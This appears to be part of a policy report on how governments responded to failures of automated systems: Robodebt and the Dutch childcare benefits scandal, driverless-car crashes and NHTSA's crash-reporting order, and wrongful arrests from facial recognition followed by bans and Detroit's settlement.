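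The government has not restored the six-year limit on recovering old welfare debts, another of the Commission's recommendations. Automation has also spread in other services. Since November 2025, aged-care assessors have had to use a tool that converts their observations into a funding level, without being able to override the result. The tool lowered the level of support for some people who had asked for a reassessment because their health had declined. In October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the department had run the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to offer reviews in exceptional circumstances from January 2027.

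Disability law has also moved towards more automation. In August 2026, Parliament passed a bill on the national disability insurance scheme that, as drafted, allowed computers to make decisions involving discretion or judgement. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority later checks it against their income and actual childcare costs. In 2013, news that a Bulgarian gang had organised false benefit claims led politicians to demand tougher controls. The authority already read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove they had paid the last €200 of their own share of the costs might have to repay the full amount.

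From 2013 the tax authority also used a risk model to choose which claims to check. The model was trained on earlier claims and scored new ones, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff who checked a claim were not told why its score was high, so they had little chance of noticing if the reason was a bad one.

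The risk model was only one of the ways families came under suspicion. In 2014, investigators who suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong. A risk score could bring a family to the authority's attention, but the all-or-nothing rule made the debt ruinous. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer but would not have reduced the debts.

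The warnings resemble those in Australia. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven families and called for compensation. The same year, a lawyer at the tax authority wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate them, but managers did not follow the advice. Appeals to the courts did not help much, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents, as did journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL.

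In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee that had questioned ministers and officials under oath concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned on 15 January 2021. The political consequences were limited, since an election was due in March anyway. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won it, and he went on to lead the next government.

The Dutch government offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 it had recognised around 40,000. Compensation has been slow because officials must reconstruct years of decisions for each family, and many parents have sought more than the standard sum.

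### The algorithm register

Days after the resignation, the Dutch parliament called for a public register of the algorithms that government uses. Amsterdam had already opened a city register in September 2020, so the scandal more plausibly explains why the national government took up the idea than where the idea came from.

The Dutch national algorithm register opened in December 2022 with about a hundred entries and had several hundred by late 2024. Each entry describes what an algorithm is for and, if the agency fills in the form properly, which data it uses and how people supervise it. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems across 70 central government bodies, and only 5 percent of the systems were in the register. This somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the Court included experiments and minor office tools that the register was never meant to cover. However,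 the Court counted only systems that agencies reported themselves, so it may have missed some.

Dutch ministries have promised to register their most consequential systems, but as of 2025 no Dutch statute required them to. By this report's definition, the register is therefore closer to guidance than to a lasting change. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to enter high-risk systems, including many that decide on benefits, in a European database. The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

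### Why recognition came late

Like other slow harms, the two cases became focusing events in Birkland's sense only near the end. The people affected were spread across each country and had no easy way to find one another. Many were ashamed of their debt or assumed they had made a mistake. The Royal Commission blamed politicians of both main parties for decades of talk that set taxpayers against welfare recipients, although it heard evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule. A public that expects cheating can see a rise in the number of debts as a sign that the system is working.

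Complaints procedures also split one policy failure into thousands of individual disputes, each of which an agency could resolve by correcting a file or rewording a letter. Amato's case was different because the government could not concede her debt without undermining the others, and its concession gave officials and the public a specific event to react to. The committee's report provided a similar event in the Netherlands.

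Journalists had already reported that income averaging in Australia produced absurd debts and that Dutch parents were losing their homes and savings. Formal inquiries could establish who had known about these problems. In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 380 notices demanding information or documents, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Leaked papers alone could hardly have supported a finding that officials hid the need for legislation. Without that finding, there would have been little reason to rewrite the rules for Cabinet proposals or strengthen the Ombudsman.

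The Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026 the NACC found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (Kate Chaney, *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026). One former official had misled another department during the preparation of the 2015 Cabinet submission, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The findings are not criminal convictions, and the NACC did not refer anyone for prosecution.

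An inquiry can lead to reform only if a government or parliament is willing to start one, and it cannot force anyone to carry out its recommendations. Australia's inquiry began only after voters had removed the party responsible, almost three years after the income averaging had ended. In February 2024, three years after the Dutch government resigned over its benefits scandal, a second parliamentary inquiry warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

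### Do the reforms address the causes?

Faulty software was a minor cause of the failure in Australia, and in the Netherlands the discriminatory model made a harsh policy worse. Both governments applied a rule that was unlawful or grossly disproportionate, made people prove that they owed nothing, and ignored those who objected. The reforms address some of these failures better than others.

Australia has done the most to stop warnings from being ignored. An official who conceals documents from the Ombudsman now risks breaking a specific law, and tribunal decisions that reject an agency's method should become public. The changes to Cabinet procedure aim to prevent unlawful policy, but they depend on honest answers. The 2015 proposal included a statement on whether legislation was necessary, and that statement was false. The requirement to state whether the government's solicitor agrees makes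 a false statement harder to sustain, but a later Cabinet can drop the requirement without a vote in Parliament.

The burden of proof has received the least attention. The government stopped relying on averaging alone, but no general law prevents an agency from treating another weak inference as true until the citizen disproves it. The aged-care tool is a different kind of system, but it also left people to contest an automated result that their assessor could not correct. Terry Carney, who ruled against Robodebt debts as a tribunal member in 2017, accepts in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better, but argues that they do little about the more powerful structural sources of such harm.

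The Dutch reforms did more to change the rule itself. After the court changed its position, parliament amended benefits law in 2020 so that the authority could reclaim money in proportion to the error and take hardship into account. In the example above, the parent should now face a debt nearer to €200 than €10,000. But parents still receive the money in advance and risk having to pay some of it back, and governments have repeatedly delayed a plan to pay childcare providers directly. The register would have made it easier to discover the nationality input, but not that the debts were disproportionate.

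| Case record | Australia: Robodebt | Netherlands: childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| First official response | Under a year: online launch in September 2016, Ombudsman's report in 2017 | About three years: Eindhoven stoppages in 2014, Ombudsman's report in 2017 |
| First binding rule | About eight years: the new tribunal's publication duty in 2024, then the Ombudsman law in 2025. The 2019 court orders covered one person's debt | About six years: amendments to benefits law in 2020, after a change in court rulings in 2019 |
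| In force in December 2026 | Ombudsman law and new tribunal; no general framework or audit body for automated decisions | The 2020 amendments to benefits law; a national register that no Dutch statute required agencies to use as of 2025 |
| Evidence of enforcement | Court-approved settlements and findings against individuals, all based on other laws | A €2.75 million fine under privacy law; compensation for around 40,000 parents by 2025 |
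| Does the rule address the cause? | Partly: strongest on ignored warnings, weakest on the burden of proof | Largely for disproportionate debts; only partly for hidden or discriminatory selection |

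## Driverless car crashes and the crash-reporting order

A fatal car crash gets official attention the same night, whereas welfare recipients in Australia and the Netherlands spent years trying to get officials to see their debts as one problem. When companies began testing driverless cars on public roads in the United States, the country already had one agency that investigates serious crashes and another that oversees recalls. Some states also required testing permits, which they could revoke. Crashes in Arizona in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023 tested these arrangements.

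### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. It determines the probable cause of accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot write rules or fine anyone. Two months after the crash, it reported that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact. At 43 miles per hour, that was probably enough time to brake and avoid killing her, according to KQED's *Uber Self-Driving Car Had Disabled Emergency Brake System Before Fatal Crash*.

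The software did not consistently classify her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicycle. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop safely. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to prevent erratic stops, and relied on the employee to brake, although the system was not designed to alert her.

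Connecticut Public (2018) reported that the operator told investigators she had been monitoring the system's display and had not used her phones until after the crash. Tempe police concluded that she had been watching a television talent show. In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly, and for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had recently cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, and managers seldom checked the recordings that would have shown an operator looking at a phone.

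Arizona's light oversight was another contributing factor. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit. Uber took the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor welcomed them. This is policy diffusion by competition, in which a state attracts a company by regulating it less. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

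### Did Tempe lead to the federal order?

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It came more than three years after the Tempe crash, and the link between the two is weaker than the sequence suggests.

The idea of mandatory crash reporting predates the Tempe crash. In 2017, after a fatal Florida crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report crashes and miles driven with such systems switched on. After Tempe, the NTSB instead asked that developers submit safety self-assessments for NHTSA to evaluate. NHTSA had invited such assessments but did not make them compulsory. In its crash-reporting order, NHTSA cited the technology's rapid evolution and its testing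 on public roads as reasons for requiring reports. Tempe probably added to the case for better information, but Tesla crashes were at least as prominent by 2021.

An existing statute allowed NHTSA to order any person to file reports, so it did not need a new law. Its earlier sources of information were poor. Manufacturers' regular reports arrived quarterly, did not identify vehicles with automated systems, and covered a death only if someone had alleged a defect.

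### How the order works

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the current version. It works in five steps.

1. NHTSA serves the order on named companies that make vehicles or driving systems, or operate automated vehicles. There were 108 in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and 106 by the middle of 2026. Private motorists have no duty to report.
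2. A company checks which kind of system was involved. "Level 2" driver assistance can steer and brake at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged. An "automated driving system" can do all of the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi.
3. It checks whether the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it. The 30 seconds matter because a system may hand control back just before impact.
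4. It reports by a deadline that depends on the harm. The clock starts when the company receives information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the claim.
5. NHTSA publishes the reports. A company may ask it to withhold three items: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. The public may therefore learn that a crash occurred without learning how.

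A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The first amendment, in August 2021, moved reporting to an online portal and changed little else. The second took effect in May 2023 and included some changes the industry had sought, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The third took effect in June 2025 and cut the requirements more substantially.

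| Most serious result of the crash | Deadline before June 2025 | Deadline since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a person on foot or a bicycle struck | One day, with an update within ten days | Five days |
| Airbag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away, automated driving system | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away, Level 2 system | Five days | No report |
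| Lesser damage, automated driving system | Following month, for every crash | Following month, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or the car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved |
| Lesser damage, Level 2 system | No report | No report |

For example, a company must still file a monthly report if its robotaxi scrapes a pole and does $300 of damage, but it no longer has to if another driver bumps the robotaxi at a red light and does the same amount of damage.

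Late in 2024, one of Donald Trump's transition teams recommended scrapping the order, according to a Reuters report cited in Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025). The administration narrowed it instead. In March 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on extending its authorisation to collect the reports, and most of the 14 responses expressly supported an extension. In May, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged while it sought three more years of approval from the White House budget office. The order itself runs until April 2028.

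NHTSA says most companies now have over five years of reporting experience, trained staff and established procedures. This fits Romano's point about companies that have already paid to comply.

### Burden and misleading counts

Companies objected most to the one-day deadline. They had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, and they argued that rushed reports were more likely to contain mistakes. NHTSA largely agreed, because its follow-up often did not begin for several days and companies usually telephoned about the worst crashes anyway. It also stopped requiring duplicate reports of the same crash, for example from a carmaker and a software supplier.

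NHTSA estimates in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that complying with the order now takes companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. It puts the labour cost at about $2.4 million, or an average of roughly $22,000 for each of the 110 companies it expects the order to cover. That is a small sum for a carmaker, though it could matter more to a start-up.

The other complaint is that the published totals mislead. William Kenton Marsh, the head of a small company, objects that "crash" is a loaded word that covers many events manufacturers cannot influence. He asks for standard categories and measures in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01* (Marsh, 2026). The 2025 amendment partly addresses this complaint by dropping minor bumps caused by other drivers, but NHTSA declined to change the definition again in 2026.

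The crash counts are easy to misread. NHTSA expects 5,425 reports a year of crashes involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving Level 2 systems, although far more cars have Level 2. Nearly half of the first figure is lesser crashes that nobody has to report for Level 2. Without them, it falls to 2,810. Robotaxi operators also monitor their fleets closely, while a carmaker may never learn that a private owner's car was in a crash. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from the order's data alone until companies also report miles driven, as the NTSB wanted in 2017.

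NHTSA warns on its data page that one crash may appear more than once and that companies have sometimes recorded the wrong type of system. Consumer Reports is more concerned about missing crashes, and criticised the 2025 version of the order for doing little about underreporting. These problems are good reasons not to rank companies by their totals, but weaker reasons to stop collecting reports, since NHTSA mainly uses them to decide which crashes to investigate. The IIHS (2026), a safety research body funded by insurers, notes that the order is the only national crash-reporting requirement for these vehicles.

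### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was programmed to do after one, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

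Cruise employees met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, said the employees had shown it the video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the whole video in several meetings but had internet problems. The firm also found that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud, although many people at the company already knew of it. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA under the standing order also left out the dragging.

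The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The DMV's two main reasons were that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to fix their software, and its chief executive resigned.

In 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports and put the company under closer supervision. Cruise also admitted that year, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and paid another $500,000. In December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

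The fines were tiny compared with that figure. Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more, because it could no longer run its service in its home city while Waymo, its main competitor and a sister company of Google, kept operating there. General Motors attributed the closure to the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market, so the crash was probably not the only reason. Because the standing order legally required Cruise to describe the crash, leaving out the worst part was an offence. Australia created a comparable duty for its officials only in 2025, after Robodebt.

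### California's rules since Cruise

In April 2026, the DMV adopted a general revision of its rules. Several provisions deal with the kinds of trouble that robotaxis had caused in San Francisco, though the DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), did not mention Cruise. The revision also served the industry by opening the state to driverless trucks, a change the Teamsters union is suing over.

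A company must now test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each stage requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles, software and operations are safe. Police can issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. They must also report miles driven, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck, so California will have some of the context that the federal counts lack. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) describes a further rule that penalises companies whose cars block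 first responders for more than 30 minutes.

The revision also lets the DMV restrict where, when and how fast a company's cars may drive, without suspending its whole permit. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

Waymo had begun offering freeway rides to the public a year earlier. *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix six times in April 2026, and that seven entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The software had either failed to recognise the work zones or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled 3,871 driving systems and resumed the rides in late July with updated software. On 5 November, three more cars drove into a closed section of Route 101. The next day,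 a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco.

The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo also paused freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that, to return to California's freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

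Waymo's point about collisions shows a gap in the federal order, which defines a crash as a physical impact. A company does not have to report a robotaxi that drives between traffic cones towards a road crew but misses everyone. NHTSA can still investigate such events, and Waymo described the May incursions in its recall filing, but the standing order would not have required the company to report them.

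### Why regulators could act on these failures

The DMV restricted Waymo six days after the company's cars entered the closure on Route 101. It could do so because Waymo needed the DMV's permission to operate and had to show that its cars were safe. With Robodebt, the burden of proof was on the people who had received the debts. A permit also gives a company a strong reason to be candid if the regulator is willing to withdraw it.

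Independent investigators can make criticisms that a regulator may be reluctant to make. The NTSB does not issue permits or write vehicle standards, so it could criticise Arizona and NHTSA as freely as Uber. It could also look beyond the operator's conduct. If the Tempe inquiry had stopped at the television programme on the operator's phone, the lesson would have been to hire more attentive operators, and Uber's decision to rely on one bored person would have gone unnoticed. The NTSB is now investigating a Waymo that hit a student in Santa Monica in January 2026, and NHTSA is conducting a separate evaluation.

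Regular crash reports help regulators find failures that no single crash would reveal. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, a smaller driverless-car company, after 16 reported crashes in Texas. Its cars had changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to stop for slow ones. Only one crash involved an injury, which was minor, and none would have been a focusing event by itself. By late August, Avride had filed a recall of 223 vehicles to replace the software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

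All this leads to fixes for particular cars more readily than to general rules about how cars must drive. Waymo's construction-zone recall was its sixth, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and earlier ones had dealt with flooded roads, school buses, gates and utility poles. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA told companies to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles. The federal government was still developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Eight years after the Tempe crash, companies had to report to the government when their cars hit pedestrians, but no federal standard specified how reliably the cars must recognise pedestrians.

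### Case record

The federal order meets this report's definition of a lasting change, although the Tempe crash was at most one of its causes. California's 2026 rules are less than a year old and meet the definition only because its two-year period starts at the Cruise crash. The permit system behind those rules predates both crashes.

| Case record | Federal reporting order, measured from the Tempe crash (March 2018) | California permit rules, measured from the Cruise crash (October 2023) |
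|---|---|---|
| First official response | NTSB investigation at once; preliminary report after two months | Meetings the next day; permits suspended after 22 days |
| First binding rule | Three years and three months: the standing order of June 2021 | About two and a half years: the revised rules of April 2026. The suspension used older powers |
| In force in December 2026 | The third amended order, which runs until April 2028 | The revised rules, with some provisions phased in, and the freeway restriction on Waymo |
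| Evidence of enforcement | A $1.5 million penalty against Cruise in 2024 | The Cruise suspension under the old rules; the Waymo restriction in November 2026 |
| Does the rule address the cause? | Partly: it exposes crashes and makes concealment costly, but sets no standard for software or safety drivers and misses events without a collision | Largely: safety cases, staged testing and targeted restrictions address weak company practice, though only in California |

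## Wrongful arrests from facial recognition, and the bans that followed

On 9 January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters for a watch theft he had not committed. He spent about 30 hours in jail because facial recognition software had matched his old driving licence photo to a blurry picture of the thief. The first bans on police use of the technology came before his case became public, and several American cities passed their own in the months after. Legislators have since loosened some of the restrictions or let them expire, but a narrower court settlement in Detroit is still in force.

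### How a false match became an arrest

In October 2018, a man took five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Security cameras filmed him from above in poor light, with a baseball cap shading his face. Detroit police did nothing about the theft for five months, then began their investigation with a facial recognition search, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed it on behalf of Williams, so it gives his side of the case.

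A facial recognition search turns a face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers stored for every photo in a database, and ranks the photos by similarity. No similarity score proves that two photos show the same person. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023), which Williams's lawyers commissioned, describes how Michigan State Police searched about 49 million images for the thief. They used two algorithms, each of which returned either 243 candidates or none. Williams's expired licence photo came ninth on one list and did not appear on the other. Neither algorithm returned his current licence photo, which was also in the database. A separate FBI search found no candidates.

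Large databases contain many lookalikes. If an algorithm wrongly rated one photo in a million as a close match, a search of 49 million photos would produce about 49 false matches. If the thief's photo was not in the database, everyone on both lists was innocent.

A state police analyst chose Williams from the list by eye. The analyst rated the image "poor" and noted that the hairline, ears, eyebrows and jaw were obstructed or not visible. A supervisor approved the match four minutes after receiving it. Detroit police got Williams's name without the similarity score or the other candidates. The form it came on warned that the match was only a lead and not grounds for arrest.

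A detective then put Williams's photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had not been in the shop and had only watched the video. Another detective had told her about the facial recognition match. She compared the six photos with a still from the video, so the line-up relied again on the same blurry image rather than on a witness's memory. A salesperson who had spoken to the thief face to face took no part.

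Real eyewitnesses can make the same mistake, because the software chooses a face that resembles the suspect, and that face is likely to stand out from the others in a lineup. One of Williams's lawyers called this "a rigged lineup" in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

According to the complaint, nobody had checked where Williams was at the time of the theft, and the detective's warrant request omitted that the contractor had not witnessed it. This omission made the match and the line-up look like independent pieces of evidence. Detroit's police chief later called the investigation "sloppy".

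When Detroit police arrested Williams, a policy that should have helped him had been in effect for more than three months. The September 2019 policy limited facial recognition to violent crimes and home invasions, but the police did not apply it to searches they had already run.

### Did the arrest cause the bans?

San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in May 2019. The Associated Press' *Facial recognition policy plan revised by Detroit police* notes that Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, had followed by the time Detroit was revising its draft policy. In October 2019, California adopted a three-year moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras. Police in New Jersey had wrongly arrested Nijeer Parks in February 2019, but his case was not yet public. Supporters of these early restrictions cited fears of mass surveillance and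 research showing higher error rates for darker-skinned people.

Protests against police violence spread across the United States after a Minneapolis officer killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020. By 11 June, IBM had said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon had suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft had promised not to sell the technology to US police until there was a national law. The ACLU made Williams's case public on 24 June. Boston's city council voted for a ban the same day, so the case cannot have prompted the proposal. The ban's sponsor cited racial bias and a "chilling effect on civil liberties". Jackson, Portland, Vermont and New Orleans adopted bans later in 2020, and Minneapolis and Virginia followed in 2021.

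The protests probably explain why so many places acted within a year, but the policy predated them. In Kingdon's terms, the protests changed the politics stream when the policy stream already included a tested proposal. The Williams case may have helped the later bans, but Detroit never adopted one, despite three publicly known wrongful arrests. According to Metro Times, residents had asked for a ban less than a year before Williams's arrest, and the mayor and police commissioners had refused.

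PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* points out that Robert Williams was also unusual in finding out that software was responsible for his arrest. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler describe Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail in 2021 on Maryland warrants. Police had not told the court that facial recognition had led to the warrants, and the ACLU publicised the case only in April 2026. An arrest can hardly become a focusing event while nobody knows that software contributed to it.

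### How the restrictions ended or changed

For one year from July 2021, local police in Virginia could not use facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it. In 2022 the legislature gave them general permission to use it for a list of purposes, but set an accuracy standard and barred them from using a match to establish probable cause in a warrant application. This last rule addresses a central failure in the Williams case.

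New Orleans also relaxed its ban in 2022. Murders had risen sharply, and the mayor and police wanted the technology back. The council allowed searches in violent crime investigations but required supervisors' approval and reports to the council. In May 2025, the *Washington Post* revealed that police had gone well beyond those rules by receiving live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras. The police chief had suspended the alerts a month earlier.

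California's moratorium expired on 1 January 2023, after a bill to extend it failed. Because the ban was temporary, its opponents only had to block the extension, whereas repealing a permanent ban would have required them to assemble a majority. Opponents of the expiring crisis laws that Romano proposes would have the same advantage.

The companies' promises have had mixed results. Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021, and Microsoft tightened its terms against police use in 2024. IBM signed a contract in 2023 to supply the British government with a biometrics system that includes facial matching, and said this was consistent with its promise. The algorithms in the Williams case came from two other companies, Rank One Computing and NEC, which continued to sell to police.

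Most of the city bans have survived. Yu and Wessler counted more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions with bans in April 2026, and new restrictions are still appearing. Milwaukee's police no longer use the technology, although cases that involved it are still in the courts (Blake, 2026, *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*). Kansas City, Missouri, by contrast, plans to put facial recognition cameras on buses to improve security (Mcmurray, 2026, *A city's push for facial recognition on public buses ignites debate*). Members of Congress first proposed a federal moratorium in June 2020. They reintroduced it in September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*).

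### What Detroit agreed to

Williams sued in 2021. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its procedures (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The terms, which are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), correspond closely to the failures in his case.

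| What happened to Williams | What the police must do now |
|---|---|
| Police ran a search over a shop theft | Search only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion |
| One analyst picked him from a poor image, and a supervisor quickly agreed | Reject unsuitable images, have two examiners and a supervisor approve any match, and disclose whatever makes the image unreliable |
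| Someone who had never seen the thief viewed the line-up, knowing about the match | Show line-ups only to eyewitnesses, do not tell them about the match, and use an officer who does not know which photo is the suspect's |
| The line-up was the only support for the match | Find independent evidence before holding a line-up; never seek an arrest on a match and a line-up alone |

The police must also train detectives, report their searches weekly to the civilian board and audit cases back to 2017. Until June 2028, the city may not propose weakening these protections, and either side can ask the court to enforce the agreement. The city settled without admitting liability, so the court did not have to decide whether the arrest was lawful. Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2023 when she was eight months pregnant, lost her lawsuit, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly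 accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). Court supervision in Detroit therefore depended on the city agreeing to settle.

### Evidence of compliance

Detroit police ran 102 facial recognition searches in 2023 and 27 in 2024, according to the department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025). The department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists nine searches in 2025 up to 28 December, one of which produced a lead. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists one search in the first three months of 2026. Both weekly reports record no policy violations.

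The department told BridgeDetroit that the stricter rules had led to the decline. The rules may not be the only reason, since the police had already changed their procedures in August 2023, after Woodruff sued (Biometric Update, *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*). The annual totals do not show how much of the 2024 decline came before the settlement.

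The number of wrongful arrests is a better measure than the number of searches. Yu and Wessler list 14 known cases across the country, including five arrests after June 2024. None of those five was in Detroit, where three of the earlier nine took place. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small and some cases take years to become public.

The police compile the search figures themselves, and the figures do not show whether detectives follow the line-up rules. The department says it has finished the audit of earlier cases, but it could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

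### Why did some rules last longer?

One explanation is that broad bans lose support when people become more worried about crime, which fits New Orleans well. Public interest in police reform had also faded by 2022, as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict. But fear of crime doesn't seem to be enough to end a ban, because violent crime rose across much of the United States in 2020 and 2021 and most cities kept theirs. Local police opposition may partly explain why cities differed, since Boston's police commissioner had not opposed the city's ban.

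Another explanation is that narrow rules survive because a court can enforce them. Detroit allows a rough comparison. Its 2019 policy already required analysts to verify matches and treated them only as leads, but police still arrested Woodruff. The 2024 settlement added both stricter line-up rules and court supervision, so it is hard to separate their effects. Supervision seems to matter, since police in New Orleans went beyond that city's 2022 rules, which were also narrow. Police can evade bans too. In 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had got around local bans by asking other police forces to run searches for them.

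On this evidence, outside enforcement probably matters more than whether a rule is broad or narrow. But the court's power ends in June 2028. After that, Detroit's police can ask the civilian board to relax the rules, and Williams's lawyers will no longer be able to use the settlement to stop them.

### The case for use and the case for bans

Police value facial recognition because it can suggest a name when they have only a picture. Michigan State Police argue that a ban would force examiners to compare images by hand, which would slow investigations and put the public at greater risk. Biometric Update's *Detroit police sued over alleged facial recognition use in another wrongful arrest* cites researchers who argue that the technology speeds up arrests and deters crime. The best algorithms now show very small differences between demographic groups in US government tests, according to Biometric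 Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. On this view, the Williams case was mainly a failure of detective work, which better procedures can correct.

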